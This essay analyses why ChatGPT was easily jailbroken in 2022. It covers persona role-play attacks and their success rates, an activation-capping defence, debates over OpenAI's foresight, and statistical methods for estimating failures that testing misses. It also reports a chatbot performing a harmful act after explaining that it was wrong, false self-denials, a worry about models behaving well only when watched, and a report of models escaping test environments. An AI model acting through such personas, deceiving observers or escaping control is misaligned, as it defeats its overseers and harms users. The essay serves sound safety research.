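*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for the assistant's character inside three models with public weights: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers, several of whom worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions under five descriptions of each role. For every role they averaged the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. They subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the model's normal behaviour, and called the resulting direction the assistant axis.

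They found the same direction when they looked for the way the roles differed most from one another. Evaluators and consultants lay near the assistant's end, and bards and ghosts lay near the other. A version of the axis also existed in models before post-training, where it favoured helpful human types such as therapists. Developers therefore seem to build the assistant partly from characters the model had already learned from its training text.

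The researchers tested jailbreaks with 1,100 combinations of a persona and a harmful question. The models gave harmful replies 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent for the questions alone. Pushing the activations towards the assistant's end reduced harmful replies significantly. In most cases the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

The researchers then tried a lighter intervention, which sets a minimum value along the axis:

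$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here *h* is the model's activation at one layer, *v* is the axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position along it and *τ* is the minimum. With a minimum of 5, the formula moves a position of 2 up to 5 and leaves a position of 7 unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, applying the minimum cut harmful replies to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering performance on tests of knowledge, maths, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the internal state and the behaviour changed as a result.

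Distance from the assistant does not by itself make a character harmful. Angels and demons were about equally far away, but demons gave more harmful answers. At the far end of the axis, models tended to become theatrical or mystical, which would be surprising if the assistant's main alternative were an evil twin. A persona prompt made Qwen act as a broker of inside information, but ordinary requests for explanations brought it back towards the assistant, and it then refused the next harmful question about half the time. This is evidence against Nardo's suggestion that a switch to the rebel is permanent, though it comes from only one conversation.

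### How far this applies to ChatGPT in 2022

None of these researchers tested the model that OpenAI released in November 2022. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the closest, since OpenAI announced it only three months later, and the persona prompt's 97 per cent success rate on it is consistent with how easily users jailbroke ChatGPT. The competing-objectives explanation applies well to ChatGPT, because OpenAI said it had trained the model both to follow instructions and to decline some of them. Mismatched generalisation is plausible but harder to confirm without knowing which refusals the trainers wrote.

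The findings from inside models are less certain to apply to ChatGPT. Qi and colleagues chose Llama-2 and Gemma because they thought their safety training was the closest available to that of leading commercial models, but both are small and neither came from OpenAI. Lu and colleagues note that none of their models was at the frontier, and they put the personas in the system prompt, which ChatGPT's users could not edit. Placement can make a large difference, since one persona in Wei and colleagues' tests never worked on GPT-4 as a user's message but succeeded 53 per cent of the time as a system prompt.

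ChatGPT may also have been easier to shift out of its assistant character than these later models. In 2022, the web contained few conversations with an AI assistant, so pre-training could have taught the model little about that character. Later models could learn from many ChatGPT conversations and from published jailbreaks. This is an inference, and none of the experiments measured it.

### What each explanation predicts about blocking prompts

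All the explanations predict that other prompts will still work after one is blocked, as happened with DAN. They differ on why, and on what would work better than blocking individual prompts.

| Explanation | Effect of blocking one prompt | More promising remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | Users find another instruction that conflicts with refusing | Change what training rewards |
| Mismatched generalisation | Stops that prompt and close variants | Refusal examples in many more forms |
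| Character account | Removes one description of a character | Hold the model to its default character |
| Waluigi effect | May make the opposite character easier to call up | None from RLHF, on Nardo's view |
| Shallow safety training | Closes one route to a compliant opening | Teach the model to stop partway through an answer |

The history of blocked prompts does not help us tell most of these explanations apart. When Shen and colleagues added typing errors to blocked prompts, many worked again. Mismatched generalisation predicts this, because the misspelled text no longer resembled the safety training examples. But a misspelled description still conveys the same character, so the result fits the character explanation equally well.

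The Waluigi effect makes the most distinctive prediction, that more training against a behaviour can backfire, but it has the least support from the evidence. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude against harmful role-play, and Claude resisted it almost completely. A defender could reply that a prompt could still bring out some other opposite character, but then it is hard to see what evidence would count against the conjecture.

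The remaining explanations differ most on whether a model playing a role detects that a request is harmful. If it doesn't, as mismatched generalisation suggests, a developer should add harmful requests in fictional form to the safety training. If it does but answers anyway, because the instruction to stay in character outweighs the refusal, more examples could teach it to refuse fiction in general. Claude's refusals of harmless role-play look like an example of this. Researchers could test directly whether the model detects harm by reading its internal states during a successful persona jailbreak, as *Any-Depth Alignment* did for harmful answers, and checking whether the signs of harm are weaker than when someone asks the same question plainly.

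## Did OpenAI already know that the model could be jailbroken?

OpenAI almost certainly knew before the launch that users could get past ChatGPT's refusals. Outsiders can't tell whether it knew how many ways there were or how well they worked, because it didn't publish any predictions or test results. It could probably have blocked some of the first week's prompts in advance, but nobody had a reliable way to prevent jailbreaks in general.

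### The dispute of December 2022

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had warned for years about the dangers of advanced AI, thought the first day's jailbreaks had taken OpenAI by surprise. He wrote that the company probably believed it was trying hard to take precautions, but that it had nobody who was really creative at breaking things, let alone as creative as "the combined internet".

A commenter on LessWrong replied that this showed a poor understanding of the company. The commenter argued that the attacks were not hard to find, and noted that OpenAI had warned in its launch post that the model would sometimes respond to harmful instructions. The commenter considered three explanations for that warning if the jailbreaks were a surprise, and found none plausible. OpenAI might have written it as a hedge without having seen a single failure, thought that the model complied at random about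 1 per cent of the time whatever the wording, or found wordings that worked and assumed that Twitter's users would not. The commenter thought that users had probably found funnier and more consistent attacks than OpenAI had, but that OpenAI's real limitation was having no working strategy for stopping them.

If a model complies with 1 per cent of harmful requests, its failures might be random, with every wording working about once in a hundred tries, or one wording in a hundred might work every time. A tester who measured only the average could not distinguish the two, but in the second case one user can post the successful wording for everyone else to copy. OpenAI's warning was consistent with both. The launch post said that the model was sensitive to phrasing, but its example was a question that produced a claim of ignorance under one wording and a correct answer under another. Readers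 could not have learned from the post that a single role-play prompt would work for one harmful request after another.

Yudkowsky later said that much of his impression that OpenAI was surprised came from ChatGPT denying abilities that it displayed when asked differently. He had assumed that OpenAI's trainers taught it these denials and thought they were mostly true. The reply was that OpenAI's researchers could not plausibly have thought their training had removed the abilities. The model might have generalised to false denials from a few examples in which the assistant said it could not browse the internet. One participant found that ChatGPT denied being able to generate random numbers about 80 per cent of the time, which OpenAI is unlikely to have taught it on purpose. Yudkowsky came to accept that OpenAI had not trained the denials in detail. That weakened one of his reasons for thinking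 the company was surprised, but he still wanted better evidence that it was not.

### Predictions and hashes

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone at OpenAI had written down a useful prediction before the launch, and expected that many there had since convinced themselves they had foreseen the jailbreaks. He suggested that a developer should write down its predictions and share them internally, in enough detail that a much milder outcome would prove them wrong. "Users will find a role-play prompt that works for most harmful requests within a day" would be specific enough, but "Some users will get past the refusals" would not, since it would be true even if only ten people managed it in a month.

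Outsiders would need public evidence that OpenAI already knew. OpenAI could have announced at launch that it knew of some classes of attack that reliably worked, that it expected users to find some of them immediately, and that it planned to keep ChatGPT running anyway. Yudkowsky thought it would be even more credible to publish hashes of the top four attacks, then reveal the original text once users had found those attacks.

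A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of text. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a text of any length into a string of 64 letters and digits. The same text always produces the same hash, while changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown text from its hash, or to find two texts with the same hash.

To use one here, the developer would write a description *m* of an attack, including the prompt and how often it worked. It would add a string of random characters *r* and publish

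$$c = H(m \,\|\, r)$$

where *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two texts end to end. The random characters prevent guessing. Without them, an outsider could hash thousands of likely descriptions, such as "ask for the answer as a poem", and see whether any matched. After users discovered the attack, the developer would publish *m* and *r*, and anyone could compute the hash and compare it with *c*. A match would show that the developer had written exactly that description by the day it published *c*, and until then the hash would have told attackers nothing about the method.

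A developer could still mislead people by publishing 200 hashes of vague guesses and later revealing only the five that came true. Limiting the number to four would make this much harder, but the developer would also have to promise to reveal all four descriptions, including those of attacks that users never found. A hash would show how severe the developer thought an attack was only if the description included success rates, and it wouldn't show whether the developer could have fixed the fault. A company might also have reason to refuse to publish hashes, since a match would prove that it had released the model knowing about the attack.

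OpenAI does not seem to have done anything of this kind in 2022. *OpenAI's alignment plan is not S.M.A.R.T*, a critique of the company's plan for making AI systems do what people intend, noted that the plan called for transparency about how well its techniques worked in practice. The critique claimed that ChatGPT's launch had apparently not gone as OpenAI expected. When a commenter objected, its author conceded that the jailbreaks were only weak evidence of this, and said the complaint was that people had to speculate about what OpenAI expected at all.

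Internal messages can also help show what a company knew, if they become public. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* describes emails in which two employees told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The employees sent the emails months before the models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face in 2026. The *New York Times* viewed the messages, so the evidence of a warning does not depend on anyone's memory. No similar message about jailbreaks from before ChatGPT's launch appears to have become public.

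### What OpenAI's staff said in March 2023

In the interview with Heaven, about three months after the launch, OpenAI's Leike said it was "not like we didn't know that jailbreaking was possible". His colleague Agarwal said users had to try "convoluted methods", so the jailbreaks were not something OpenAI had "completely missed" and were not very surprising.

Both had an interest in saying this, because the alternative was to admit that amateurs had surprised the company within hours. They had also spent the intervening months dealing with jailbreaks, which can make an event seem more predictable than it was. But their claim was also partly unflattering, since it meant that OpenAI had knowingly released a model people could break.

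The claim was also limited, because OpenAI could have missed a good deal without having "completely missed" anything. Leike added that it was "very hard to foresee everything" that happens once a system is in the real world, which was why OpenAI put so much emphasis on monitoring. Agarwal called the methods convoluted but also said it was "quite easy" to write prompts that got past the refusals. Both descriptions may be right, since DAN was elaborate but took Walker little time to test. The ease matters more for judging OpenAI's foresight, because a tester can find an easy attack even if it looks strange.

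In a February 2023 blog post quoted by Fortune (2023), OpenAI acknowledged that its fine-tuning process was "imperfect" and sometimes fell short of what the company intended. That statement is too general to show what anyone knew in November 2022.

### Whether OpenAI knew that attacks existed

OpenAI's researchers almost certainly knew that ChatGPT's refusals could fail, and there is enough evidence from before the launch that we have little need to rely on Leike's statement. In March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had written that InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions. Goodside had publicly demonstrated prompt injection on GPT-3 in September, and Anthropic's staff had found role-play attacks on their own chatbot through informal testing and reported them. OpenAI also warned of failures in the launch post.

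Yudkowsky's remark is therefore wrong if he meant that OpenAI thought nobody could jailbreak the model. He may have meant that the company underestimated how vulnerable the model was, which is much harder to rule out.

### Whether it knew their range and severity

Nobody has published a list of the attacks OpenAI knew about, or a success rate for any of them, but the company's behaviour after the launch gives some indirect evidence. It apparently blocked the short version of the test-mode trick within about a day, and could presumably have done so before the release if its testers had already found that wording. So either the testers had missed it or the company had decided it was not worth blocking. According to Agarwal, staff spent weeks assessing the worst examples from users, which also suggests that at least some of those examples were new to them.

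One commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the quick fixes, arguing that OpenAI had always planned to collect attacks from users. ChatGPT sometimes coloured a request red to mark it as illegitimate but still answered it, and users could report bad replies with a feedback button. A company that mainly wanted to prevent bad answers would have withheld them. The argument fits OpenAI's stated wish for feedback, but OpenAI also expected its filter to flag some harmless text, which was another good reason to warn users instead of blocking them. Even if OpenAI did plan to collect attacks, that would not mean it knew which ones users would find.

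### Whether it could have fixed them

On 4 December, Willison (2022), in *A new AI game*, left open whether anyone could fix these faults. He argued that if a safe chatbot was impossible, the public needed to understand this to have an informed discussion of the consequences.

People on LessWrong suggested several reasons why jailbreaks were hard to fix. One was that training a model to resist attacks requires examples of attacks, which cost more to produce than ordinary training data. One commenter conjectured that a model can learn a narrow patch against using an ability more easily than it can lose the ability, because the ability depends on parts of the network that serve many other purposes. A request for the same information in verse might then get around the patch. This was speculation at the time, but Wei and colleagues' later results on mismatched generalisation are consistent with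 it. Another commenter expected resistance to jailbreaks to be easier to achieve than factual accuracy, though still difficult.

Scott Alexander gave a rough sense of the cost in a December 2022 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had tried to train a story-writing model never to include violence. It needed about 6,000 examples of bad outputs to halve the rate of failures, and people who were clever with prompts could still get violent scenes. Alexander guessed that another 6,000 might halve the rate again. If so, the rate after *n* examples would be

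$$r(n) = r_0 \times 2^{-n/6000}$$

where *r₀* is the rate at the start. About 60,000 examples would then cut failures a thousandfold, but no number would eliminate them. This is only an illustration, because ChatGPT had to refuse many kinds of request and Redwood's model had to avoid only one.

More training can also replace one fault with another. Alexander assumed that OpenAI's raters wanted answers to be helpful, true and inoffensive, and gave an example in which ChatGPT avoided saying that men are taller than women on average. Penalising offensive answers can thus lead the model to give false ones, and penalising unhelpful answers can encourage it to invent facts.

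A delay could still have helped with the most obvious attacks. Claude resisted role-play attacks in Wei and colleagues' tests, which suggests that OpenAI might have achieved something similar with a few more months of work, though its model would then have refused some novelists' requests. The LessWrong commenter was right that no general remedy existed, but if they meant that OpenAI could have done nothing about the first week's jailbreaks, they were mistaken.

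### The case for releasing with weak safeguards

The same commenter defended OpenAI's choice to release ChatGPT with safeguards that people could get around, rather than withhold it or release it with no safeguards. The commenter argued that the added harm was small because people could easily find the forbidden information with Google, and coaxing the chatbot into answering in verse was not much more convenient. In the commenter's view, OpenAI was probably more worried about bad publicity and about nudging ordinary users in bad directions, and safeguards that failed only when someone tried to bypass them mostly dealt with both.

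Fortune reported that Alex Albert used a jailbreak to get instructions for picking locks and building weapons. The argument about Google works well for the lock-picking instructions, since hobbyists publish similar ones openly. It is less convincing for the weapon instructions, where its strength depends on the weapon and on whether the instructions were accurate.

The comparison between a chatbot and a search engine is weakest for text that people want written for them. Lawfare reported in February 2023 that it was "not very difficult" to turn ChatGPT into a foul bigot, and pointed out that many bigots would find mass-producing hate speech fun and profitable. A search engine can only find existing abuse, whereas a chatbot can write as much new abuse as the user wants. Lawfare also recalled that OpenAI had refused to release GPT-2, a far weaker model, in 2019. OpenAI had at first withheld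 the full version because it feared this sort of misuse.

The commenter also thought that a visible failure had some value, because it gave researchers inside and outside OpenAI a clear problem to work on and let a competitor show that it could do better. Neither would have happened if OpenAI had concealed the fault or not tried to prevent it.

OpenAI's staff put more weight on learning from how people used a model. Schulman told Heaven that "you can't wait until your system is perfect to release it", and Fedus thought repeatedly deploying a model, getting feedback and refining it would produce the best technology. The commenter suspected that OpenAI exaggerated this benefit to justify releasing products faster, because its researchers already understood failures like these.

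This defence is in tension with the claim of foresight, because the more OpenAI already knew about the attacks, the less it could learn from users' jailbreaks. The company could still have known the main ideas, such as role-play, while learning from users which wordings worked and how often people tried them. That seems the most plausible reading of what Leike and Agarwal said, and it would mean that OpenAI chose to find out how serious a known fault was by releasing the product.

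### The case against

Alexander expected OpenAI to solve its immediate publicity problem, and did not claim that ChatGPT's jailbreaks had done serious damage. He suspected that OpenAI had released the chatbot to use the public as "free labor" for finding prompts that made it misbehave. He thought that within months or years ChatGPT might become as secure as ordinary software, which intelligence agencies and a few obsessives can break but most people use as intended.

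He objected that leading AI companies could not control their products. OpenAI had put a great deal of effort into preventing certain answers, and users got them anyway. He would have worried less if the people building these systems had said they had a stronger technique ready for more powerful ones, but those he had spoken to freely admitted that they did not. So he agreed with the LessWrong commenter that there was no working remedy. The commenter, who also saw a large risk of catastrophe from future AI, thought the jailbreaks had little bearing on whether OpenAI should have released ChatGPT, and that the hype and faster competition the release would cause were a stronger objection.

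Alexander mostly rejected the hope that a more intelligent model would understand what its developer wanted. When users asked ChatGPT to pretend to be Yudkowsky, it explained in his voice why what it was doing was wrong, and then did it. Lawfare similarly found that ChatGPT could state the standards it was supposed to meet but could not enforce them against a clever user. Both observations show that a developer cannot rely on a chatbot's description of its own rules, though they don't show what the model understood internally.

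He also worried about systems intelligent enough to notice they were in training. Such a system could behave well while its developer was watching and misbehave later, so the developer would have no bad examples to correct. In his view, ChatGPT could not do this, but OpenAI's method was unprepared for a system that could.

Another LessWrong commenter was more optimistic, and argued for frequently releasing models that were each only slightly more capable than the last. Early failures would then be embarrassing rather than ruinous, and would attract attention and money to safety. Someone replied that some safeguards might fail only once a system was powerful enough to make the failure irreversible. There would probably be some warning first, but perhaps not a dramatic one. Alexander thought that fixing faults after release could work for ChatGPT and OpenAI's next few products, but not for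 a system where a single failure would be disastrous. He saw no incentive for OpenAI to change this approach until the approach started to fail.

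## How much can a small test miss when millions will use the system?

A test of a few thousand conversations can easily miss a failure that will occur a hundred times or more once millions of people use the system. Statistical methods can estimate how much a test has missed, and some can forecast failures that no tester has seen. But these methods assume users will ask in roughly the same ways as the testers, which is hard to justify when users are looking for jailbreaks.

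### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a chatbot fails in one conversation in 100,000, and its developer tests 10,000 conversations before release. If *p* is the failure rate and *n* the number of independent tests, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^n = 1-(1-0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.095$$

The developer therefore has a 9.5 per cent chance of noticing the fault. If the public then has 10 million conversations with the chatbot, the expected number of failures is 100. The developer would need about 300,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once. The table gives illustrative figures for other rates.

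| Failure rate | Chance of appearing in 10,000 tests | Expected failures in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 10 |

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that behaviour a developer never observed during testing is likely to become prominent after release.

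This comparison is somewhat unfair to red teamers because it treats a test like an ordinary conversation. Most users never attack a chatbot. If one public conversation in 1,000 is an attempted jailbreak, 10 million conversations contain 10,000 attempts, which is no more than the testers made if all their tests were attacks. For jailbreaks, the public's advantage depends less on the number of conversations than on how varied the attacks are and what users do after one succeeds.

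### What a clean test rules out

A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually look for the rate at which *n* tests would all pass only 5 per cent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

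The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. The result is called the rule of three. After 10,000 clean tests, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, which would mean up to 3,000 failures in 10 million conversations. The true number could be far lower, but the test can't show that.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent, whereas red teamers often try many versions of one idea. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) corrects for this when it counts jailbreaks. It breaks each one into components and ignores those that all the jailbreaks have in common. The similarity *ρ* of two jailbreaks is then the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. If all the jailbreaks have equal weight, the effective number is

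$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n^2}{\sum_{u,v}\rho_{uv}}$$

where the sum runs over every pair, including each jailbreak paired with itself. Suppose 10,000 tests consist of 100 unrelated ideas, each tried in 100 nearly identical versions. The sum is then 100 × 100², or one million, and the effective number of tests is only 100. Putting that into the rule of three gives a bound of 3 in 100, or up to 300,000 failures in 10 million conversations. This is a rough use of the correction, but it shows how little the raw number of tests can mean.

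Repeating a prompt is useful because the replies vary. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five models with public weights, without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the questions harmfully when it gave only its most likely reply, and 74.0 per cent harmfully at least once when the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each question. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent. Another model judged the replies, and its mistakes may explain some of the increase, since one false alarm in 10,000 replies would be enough to count a question as answered harmfully.

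### Attacks that no tester tries

More tests do not help if none of them uses the attack that works. Let *t* be the share of tests that use a certain attack class, and *f* the share of those attempts that succeed. The chance that *n* tests miss it completely is

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1 - tf)^n$$

Suppose role-play works half the time. If one test in 1,000 uses it, the chance of missing it in 10,000 tests is under 1 per cent. If no tester thinks of it, *t* is zero and the developer will miss it however many tests it runs.

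If one public conversation in 1,000 then uses role-play, the developer can expect 5,000 failures in 10 million conversations, which is more than the upper bound of 3,000 from the rule of three. The calculation was correct, but the bound applied only to requests like those the testers had made.

A user may get a harmful answer just by rewording a question. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful questions in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the probability that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent.

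### Good-Turing estimates

The successes that testers do find contain some information about those they missed. If most types of successful attack have turned up many times, new types are probably rare. If many have turned up only once, there are probably more to come. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this idea while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. Their estimate of the probability that the next success will be of a new type is

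$$\hat{U} = \frac{N_1}{N}$$

where *N* is the number of successes so far and *N₁* is the number of types seen exactly once. Suppose testers have 200 successful attacks, and 12 types appear only once among them. The estimate is 12/200, so about 6 per cent of further successes should be of new types.

This works because, if one success is removed from the list, its type is missing from the other 199 only if that success was the sole example. That is true of 12 of the 200, and each of these 12 would have revealed a new type if it had come last.

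The result depends heavily on what counts as a type of jailbreak. Liu and colleagues sorted 78 jailbreaks into ten patterns, while Shen and colleagues found 131 clusters in a larger collection. A developer who counts broad patterns will soon stop seeing new types, but if every wording is its own type, almost every success will be new.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the method to software testing with fuzzers, programs that feed other programs huge numbers of generated inputs to find faults. It compared a fuzzer's discoveries to an ecologist's discoveries of species in a rainforest. The method can then estimate the remaining risk even if the fuzzer has found no vulnerability. In tests on six programs, totaling 8.2 months of computing time, the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the fuzzer ran longer. But they cover only what the same fuzzer would find next, and an attacker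 may use a different tool. Red teamers also make far fewer attempts than a fuzzer.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea beyond situations a developer has never seen to include those it has seen too few times to judge how reliable a system is. This suits jailbreaks because a developer can't tell from a single success how often an attack works.

Developers who keep testing until the estimate looks low face another problem, because some low estimates occur by chance. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, designed a rule that lets them check after every test. They imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the chance of a new type of failure is below some tolerance *u*. Each test multiplies the gambler's money by

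$$1 + \lambda(u - x)$$

where *x* is 1 if the test reveals a new type of failure and 0 otherwise, and *λ* sets the size of the bet. While the chance is still above *u*, the gambler loses money on average and has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 units. The developer can therefore stop at 20. In the simplest version, with a tolerance of 10 per cent and *λ* equal to 1, each uneventful test adds 10 per cent and each new type of failure destroys 90 per cent. It takes 32 uneventful tests in a row to get from 1 to 20 units, compared with 29 clean tests if the developer had fixed the number in advance. The full method averages over different bet sizes and starting points.

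Li and colleagues tried the rule on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 types. Reaching a tolerance of 10 per cent took about 3,000 sessions on average. If a developer then released the system for 10 million sessions, the guarantee would still allow up to a million sessions with a type of failure that the testers had never seen. The rule can correct for differences between testers and users only if the developer knows how much more common each task is among users, and it cannot correct for attacks that testers never try.

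### Capture-recapture estimates

A developer with two separate teams can learn something from the overlap between their findings. Ecologists count animals in a similar way: they catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a later catch. Suppose one team finds 40 faults, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The team with 40 had already found 12 of the other's 30, or 40 per cent. If those 30 are a fair sample of all faults, its own 40 make up about 40 per cent of the total, which is therefore

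$$\hat{N} = \frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100$$

Together the teams have found 58 different faults, so about 42 remain.

This estimate is too low if the teams think alike. Suppose there are 200 faults, but people with the teams' shared background would consider only 100 of them. If both teams found all 100, their lists would be identical and the formula would give 100. The estimate can also be too high. If a manager tells the teams to cover different topics and they find only four faults in common, the estimate rises to 300.

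*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a way to estimate how many flaws software testers miss. Reviewers leave the flaws they find unfixed and see whether the quality-assurance team finds them too. A company can also plant flaws and count how many its testers catch. According to the paper, an estimate made for unchanging code may be of little use if programmers change the code quickly. In December 2022, OpenAI was updating ChatGPT's model every week.

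Capture-recapture also requires separate counts of the faults that each inspector alone found and those that both found, as *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains. A bounty scheme that records only the first report of each fault would lose that information. OpenAI has published no such counts for ChatGPT, so outsiders cannot make either estimate for its tests.

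### Copying, adaptation and time

All these formulas treat attempts as independent, but users share jailbreaks with each other. Suppose only one attempt in 100,000 finds a certain jailbreak. Testers who make 10,000 attempts will probably miss it. If a million users each try once, about ten will find it. If one of them posts it, 20,000 people copy it, and it works half of the time, there will be about 10,000 forbidden replies, far more than the ten or so that the original failure rate would predict.

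Users also adapt after a fix. Suppose a developer takes *d* days to block a jailbreak, and users take *w* days to reword it. Over many rounds, a working version is available for this share of the time:

$$\frac{d}{d+w}$$

If the developer takes seven days to block each version of a jailbreak and users take two days to find a new one, a working version is available 78 per cent of the time. Cutting the developer's time to one day reduces this to 33 per cent. A one-off test before release cannot measure how long the developer or users will take.

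*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes a way to test patches for jailbreaks. When a red teamer finds a jailbreak, the developer makes several edited versions, gives each to a different tester, and checks how well its patches work. The proposal also limits how many requests a red teamer can complete before a patch, because a real misuser might have time for only a few in a day. That limit is reasonable for one person working alone, but thousands of people can use a public jailbreak on the same day.

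Testers also have to stop, while users can keep trying to break the system for as long as the product exists. If 50 people had attacked ChatGPT for eight hours on each of the ten weekdays in OpenAI's pre-launch sprint, they would have spent 4,000 hours on it. If one in 100 of the chatbot's first million users had spent an hour trying to break it, that would have been 10,000 hours. The hours for both groups are invented.

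### Forecasts from near misses

A prompt that a model refuses once may still have a small chance of working. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these small chances to predict failures that had not yet happened. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, including Leike, who had since left OpenAI. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect test prompts and measure the probability *p* that each one produces the unwanted behaviour.
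2. Convert each probability into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of prompts expected after release.
5. Convert the score at that point back into a probability, which is the forecast for the most dangerous of the *n* prompts.

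If *S*(*ψ*) is the share of prompts scoring at least *ψ*, and the fitted line has slope *a* (a negative number) and intercept *b*, then

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad \psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

On such a line, −log *p* shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 works once in 10,000 tries, and the most dangerous in 1,000 works once in 1,000. Each tenfold increase then cuts −log *p* by a quarter, so the most dangerous prompt in 10,000 is forecast to work 0.6 per cent of the time, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 2 per cent.

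The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three types, and the line fits one of them, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues chose it partly by analogy with patterns in how language models improve during training, so its support is mainly empirical.

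The researchers tested the forecasting method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, the researchers forecast the probability that the most dangerous prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit the information. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or roughly a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong.

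Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other wording of the same answer. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. They correctly predicted 75 per cent of the time whether the most dangerous prompt would work in more than half of attempts.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated across at most three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test prompts to 10 million real ones would take four orders of magnitude. They thought the method would extend that far but had not tested it at that range. They also assumed that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and that attackers do not adapt to the model.

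### Follow-up work in 2026

Angell and colleagues made the probabilities cheaper to measure. They altered a model's internal activations so that it gave harmful replies more often, sampled from this unsafe version, and corrected for the change:

$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

*k* is the number of replies, and *h* is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the original and unsafe versions give to reply *xᵢ*. A harmful reply that the unsafe version is 1,000 times more likely to write than the original counts as one-thousandth of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing and could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. It requires access to the model's weights, which a developer has.

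They also used their estimates to accurately forecast the worst case among prompts they had set aside. But they had split 7,725 rewordings of 309 questions at random, using 30 per cent to make the forecast and 70 per cent to check it. The checking set was therefore only about twice as large as the forecasting set, and most of its prompts were rewordings of questions already in the forecasting set.

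For still rarer failures, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, broke one improbable event into a chain of more likely steps. A one-in-a-million event, for example, might be split into six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the one before. They estimated probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion, but only for very small models and only that the model would produce one particular token. The best method depended on whether they treated an underestimate as worse than an overestimate, as a developer worried about a catastrophe would.

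*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) addresses the assumption about users more directly by testing a new model on conversations that people had with earlier ones. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time. It was less accurate for small changes. The method also needs suitable conversations, and OpenAI had no public chatbot to take them from before November 2022.

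### Whether forecasting could have helped in 2022

Jones and colleagues had not yet developed their forecasting method when OpenAI tested ChatGPT. If testers had had it, and had written 1,000 role-play prompts that all failed, they might have been able to forecast that one of the next 100,000 would work. But users found working role-play prompts within a day, so a tester who tried a few would probably have seen one succeed without any forecasting.

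If no tester had tried role-play, the method would have had no relevant data to extrapolate from. Given 1,000 direct requests, it would have forecast how dangerous the worst of 100,000 direct requests would be. It therefore could not have revealed role-play attacks, though OpenAI almost certainly already knew they existed.

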